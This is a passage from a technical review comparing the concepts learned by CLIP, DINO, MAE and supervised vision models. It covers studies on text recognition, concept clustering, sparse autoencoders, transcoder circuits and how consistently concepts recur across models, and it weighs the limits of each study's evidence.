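| CLIP | 100% | 72.2 | 48.8 | 55.0 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO | 100% | 72.8 | 47.1 | 56.4 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO, any text | 50.3% | 73.0 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO, charts and documents | 1.3% | 70.7 | 47.3 | 56.2 | 40.4 |

When trained on all the images, CLIP leads Web-DINO by 9.3 points on text and charts. Web-DINO overtakes CLIP when trained only on charts and documents, so a model can learn to represent printed text without captions. Each model processed 2 billion images, counting repeats, so Web-DINO processed each image in the smallest subset about 77 times.

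The training objective may still matter, because Fan and colleagues did not train CLIP on the subsets, where it might have improved as well. They also used a multimodal language model to select the images, so language influenced Web-DINO's training data even though the data included no captions.

The effect of the objective also changes with scale. CLIP's scores mostly levelled off above 3 billion parameters, while Web-DINO's average kept rising and passed CLIP's at 5 billion. After processing 8 billion images, a 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO model had closed the gap with CLIP on text and charts. But when Fan and colleagues trained Web-DINO on ImageNet, making it larger didn't help.

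Self-supervised objectives also differ from one another. When trained on the same web images, MAE, which fills in hidden parts of images, did better than Web-DINO on text and charts at every size tested, but worse on the other categories. A result for DINO therefore doesn't necessarily hold for self-supervision in general.

### Which concepts lie close together

*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2024) compares four ViT-B/16 models: CLIP, DINO, MAE and one trained with supervision on ImageNet. It defines a concept as a possibly curved region of activation space, instead of a single direction, and finds these regions in four steps.

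1. Run a quarter of ImageNet's training images through the model. At one layer, average neighbouring patch tokens in blocks of 4 × 4 and keep one averaged vector per image.
2. Compress the vectors to fewer dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Find dense groups of points with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that allows groups of any shape and treats isolated points as noise. Each group is a concept.
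4. Give every vector a score between 0 and 1 for its membership of each concept.

The comparison between two models measures, for every pair of images, how much the images' concept scores differ in each model. Alignment is one minus the average gap between the two models' measurements. If every image belonged to exactly one concept, this would be the share of pairs that both models group together or both separate.

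The same calculation can compare individual concepts. If image i has the score P(i) for a concept in model A and Q(i) for a concept in model B, the distance between the concepts is the average over all pairs of images of

| |P(i) − P(j)| − |Q(i) − Q(j)| |

Suppose four images score (1, 1, 0, 0) in model A and (1, 0, 0, 0) in model B. The models differ on three of the six image pairs, so the distance is 0.5.

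Neither measure corrects for chance, which matters when concepts are rare. If two concepts each contain 10 of 1,000 images and share none, their distance is only 0.04, because most pairs contain no image from either concept. Overall alignment has the same weakness, because two random groupings into 100 equal clusters would agree on 98% of pairs.

Vielhaben and colleagues found that the four models were more alike in their first six layers than in later ones. DINO and MAE resembled each other more than either resembled CLIP or the supervised model. At the sixth layer, the concepts in all four models were mostly structures, shapes and parts of objects.

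At the eleventh layer, concepts from related categories lay close together in CLIP, DINO and MAE. For example, all three grouped the dog concepts, and DINO and MAE also grouped parts of the human body. The supervised model's concepts were less organised in this way. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that pushing similar classes apart may help a classifier avoid confusing them. They conclude that more supervision goes with less semantic structure.

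The evidence for this comes mainly from looking at maps that colour each concept by the broad category of its images. The clustering was least reliable for the supervised model's late layers, where UMAP distorted distances much more than in the other models. CLIP was also trained on different images from the other three models. Even if the result is correct, it concerns only how the concepts are arranged, and a supervised model could encode "poodle" and "beagle" perfectly while placing them far apart.

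### Looking for a concept in the other model

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 24,576 concepts on CLIP and DINOv2, and found striking examples that support the usual summary. One CLIP concept responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to crashes, both in photographs of cars and planes and in cartoons.

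Stevens and colleagues then searched DINOv2's dictionary for counterparts. The closest match for Brazil responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. DINOv2 had features for aspects of crashes, such as crumpled metal, but apparently none that covered crashes in every style. They attribute the difference to language supervision.

The search began with concepts chosen from CLIP, so it was bound to favour CLIP. Starting from DINOv2 might produce a list of concepts that CLIP lacks. Thasarathan and colleagues, for example, found concepts of perspective and geometry that fired only for DINOv2. A concept missing from DINOv2's dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because sparse autoencoders vary a lot between seeds and DINOv2 may encode Brazil as a combination of several features. CLIP's training images also probably included far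 more flags, landmarks and cartoons, so the difference may come from the images rather than the captions.

Stevens and colleagues also changed concepts inside the models. Suppressing "blue feathers" in CLIP changed a classifier's prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Suppressing "sand" in DINOv2 changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth" and "water". These tests show sensitivity within each model, but not which model is more sensitive to a given concept, because the concepts, tasks and heads differed.

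### Intervening in all three kinds of model

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) comes closest to a causal comparison of the three kinds of training. It applies cross-layer transcoders to CLIP, DINO and an ImageNet-supervised ViT. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the network's processing blocks add to a layer's activations instead of reconstructing the activations themselves. A cross-layer transcoder detects each concept at one layer and can use it to predict the output of that layer and later ones.

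The trained weights then provide a map of connections between concepts, which the paper calls a concept circuit. The strength of a connection is the dot product of the vector one concept writes and the vector a later concept reads, multiplied by how often both are active together. If "fur" writes (1, 2), "dog" reads (0.5, 1), and both are active together 10% of the time, the strength is 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

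Chen and colleagues tested the maps on 50 ImageNet classes by replacing the activations of each class's ten most strongly connected concepts with their average values. As a control, they did the same with random concepts.

| Model | Original accuracy | Random concepts replaced | Top ten concepts replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 62% |
| Supervised ViT | 70% | 66% | 44% |

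CLIP loses 63% of its original accuracy, the supervised model 37% and DINO 18%, so the ten concepts clearly matter in all three models. This is evidence of sensitivity in the sense used here, though to a large change in the activations rather than a tiny step.

DINO appears to spread its evidence over more concepts than CLIP does, but the dictionary may describe DINO less well because Chen and colleagues chose the transcoder's settings using CLIP. DINO's result also depends on the classification head added to it. The ten concepts differ between the models, so the table can't show which model relies more on, say, fur.

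Chen and colleagues also added up the connections between layers. CLIP's connections were densest among its deep layers, DINO's among its shallow and middle layers, and the supervised model's between neighbouring layers. They infer that CLIP relies mainly on high-level concepts and that DINO focuses on colours and textures. But the position of a connection doesn't reveal what the concepts mean, and the circuits they show for comparison cover only the class "cat". Their method also captures the attention between tokens only indirectly.

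In a more specific experiment, Chen and colleagues removed background concepts from a CLIP classifier for Waterbirds by replacing those that appeared only in the circuit for water backgrounds or only in the circuit for land backgrounds. Accuracy on waterbirds pictured against land rose from 48% to 71%, while replacing random concepts lowered it to 22%. This shows that the classifier was using background information. They report the experiment only for CLIP, but repeating it on DINO and a supervised ViT, with heads trained on the same images, would compare how much the three kinds of model rely on background.

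None of these studies applies TCAV to all three kinds of model, and few if any published studies appear to do so. They also don't edit a named concept out of the same images and compare how all three kinds respond. The evidence about how training affects concepts is therefore mostly about encoding, with some about sensitivity and very little about dependence.

### Separating objective, data, architecture and scale

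Mahner and colleagues compared 162 models, which let them vary one factor at a time. They used 22,248 photographs of objects from 1,854 categories to measure the universality of each model's 50 dimensions, meaning how consistently each dimension recurs in the other models.

The most universal dimensions were mostly semantic. People saw a shared object or meaning in 80% of them, sometimes together with a shared appearance, and found no pattern in only 4%. This suggests that many training methods produce concepts for object categories. The choice of photographs may contribute, because category-based dimensions stand out easily in a collection with 12 photographs per category.

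The table lists the comparisons in which Mahner and colleagues varied one factor and kept the others roughly constant. The p-values are corrected for multiple tests.

| What varies | Models | Effect on average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 models supervised on ImageNet | Not significant (p = 0.33) |
| Training task | 23 ResNet-50s trained on the same images | Significant (p < 0.001) |
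| Contrastive or other self-supervision | 10 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet | Not significant (p = 0.065) |
| Images alone, captions or both | 9 vision transformers trained on the same dataset | Not significant (p = 0.43) |
| ImageNet with 1,000 or about 21,000 categories | 12 models with matched architectures | Not significant (p > 0.99) |

Neither parameter count nor ImageNet accuracy predicted universality, and Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains it. Among the 23 ResNet-50s, though, the training task had a large effect. Models trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and models trained on tasks such as removing noise had the least universal ones.

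The comparison most relevant to language supervision is inconclusive. The models trained on captions alone had lower universality than those trained on images alone or on both. The estimated effect was large, accounting for about 38% of the variance, but with nine models the p-value was about 0.09 even before correction, so the data are compatible with either no effect or a substantial one.

Average universality also can't show whether two kinds of model learn the same concepts. CLIP and DINO could have the same average even if CLIP shared its text concepts with other CLIP models and DINO shared its geometric concepts with other self-supervised models. A model's resemblance to biological vision did predict its universality. Universality correlated at 0.74 with how well the model predicted activity in a visual area of the macaque brain and at 0.76 with how well it predicted people's judgements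 of similarity. Training nine models further on human similarity judgements raised universality in eight of them, which suggests that the link with human judgements is more than a coincidence.

### How well the usual summary holds

The studies agree most about text in images. CLIP separated letters more than DINO did in Liu and colleagues' tests, and it answered questions about text better in both controlled comparisons, but its advantage varies between benchmarks. Liu and colleagues found no gap on documents and charts with Vicuna. Fan and colleagues found gaps of 7 to 10 points on charts and documents, but only 3.4 points on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. They also found, using filtered datasets, that more text in the images can make up for missing captions.

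Vision models can learn object categories without captions. Matched CLIP and DINO models encode ImageNet's classes equally well, and DINO and MAE place related categories together much as CLIP does. Captions may still make categories a larger part of an embedding, which would affect similarity search. The evidence that only language supervision produces more abstract concepts, such as a country or a crash, consists of selected examples from models trained on different images.

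The claim about texture and colour depends partly on which layers are compared. All the models that Vielhaben and colleagues examined had concepts for structures and shapes halfway through the network, so comparing a middle layer of one model with a late layer of another could create the expected contrast. The evidence for the claim about geometry is somewhat better. As well as the concepts found only in DINOv2, it includes Web-DINO's lead over CLIP on vision-centric questions, which grew with model size. But that lead was only 1.4 points at 2 billion parameters, and the questions test more than geometry.

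Supervised models don't fit the summary. In Vielhaben and colleagues' study, the supervised model had the least semantic organisation, even though it was trained on semantic labels. The earlier comparison of 13 self-supervised ResNets with a supervised one found about the same range of concepts in both, but in different numbers of units. Neither study completely isolates the effect of the training objective or shows what the models' predictions depend on.

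The choice of test images can also change how similar the models appear. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that similarities between self-supervised models carry over from one dataset to another better than those between classifiers or between image-text models. A difference found between CLIP and a supervised model on ImageNet photographs may therefore not appear on other images.

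### Whether text-based tools favour text-trained models

Tools that name concepts with text can give language-supervised models an advantage, because features from encoders other than CLIP must first be mapped into CLIP's embedding space. These tools would also leave out a specific texture that has no name, however well an encoder represented it.

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) examines the concepts in Mammo-CLIP, a model that learned from mammograms (breast X-rays) and radiology reports. Researchers later applied the same framework, with a vocabulary of mammography terms, to a ResNet-101 classifier trained only on images. The ResNet's concepts matched the terms less closely than Mammo-CLIP's did, and more of the ResNet's concepts came from outside mammography. The researchers suggested that models trained only on images may give doctors less interpretable explanations.

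The difference could also come from the training images or the architecture, since Mammo-CLIP uses an EfficientNet-B5 image encoder. The vocabulary favours Mammo-CLIP, which learned to match images with reports that use similar terms. The researchers did not measure either model's accuracy on the images used to identify the concepts, so the ResNet may have recognised less in them.

Linear probes trained on mammograms that radiologists had labelled for calcifications could help separate these explanations. If the probes were as accurate on the ResNet's features as on Mammo-CLIP's, a poor match with the word "calcification" would mean that the ResNet's features contain the information but the naming method fails to label it.
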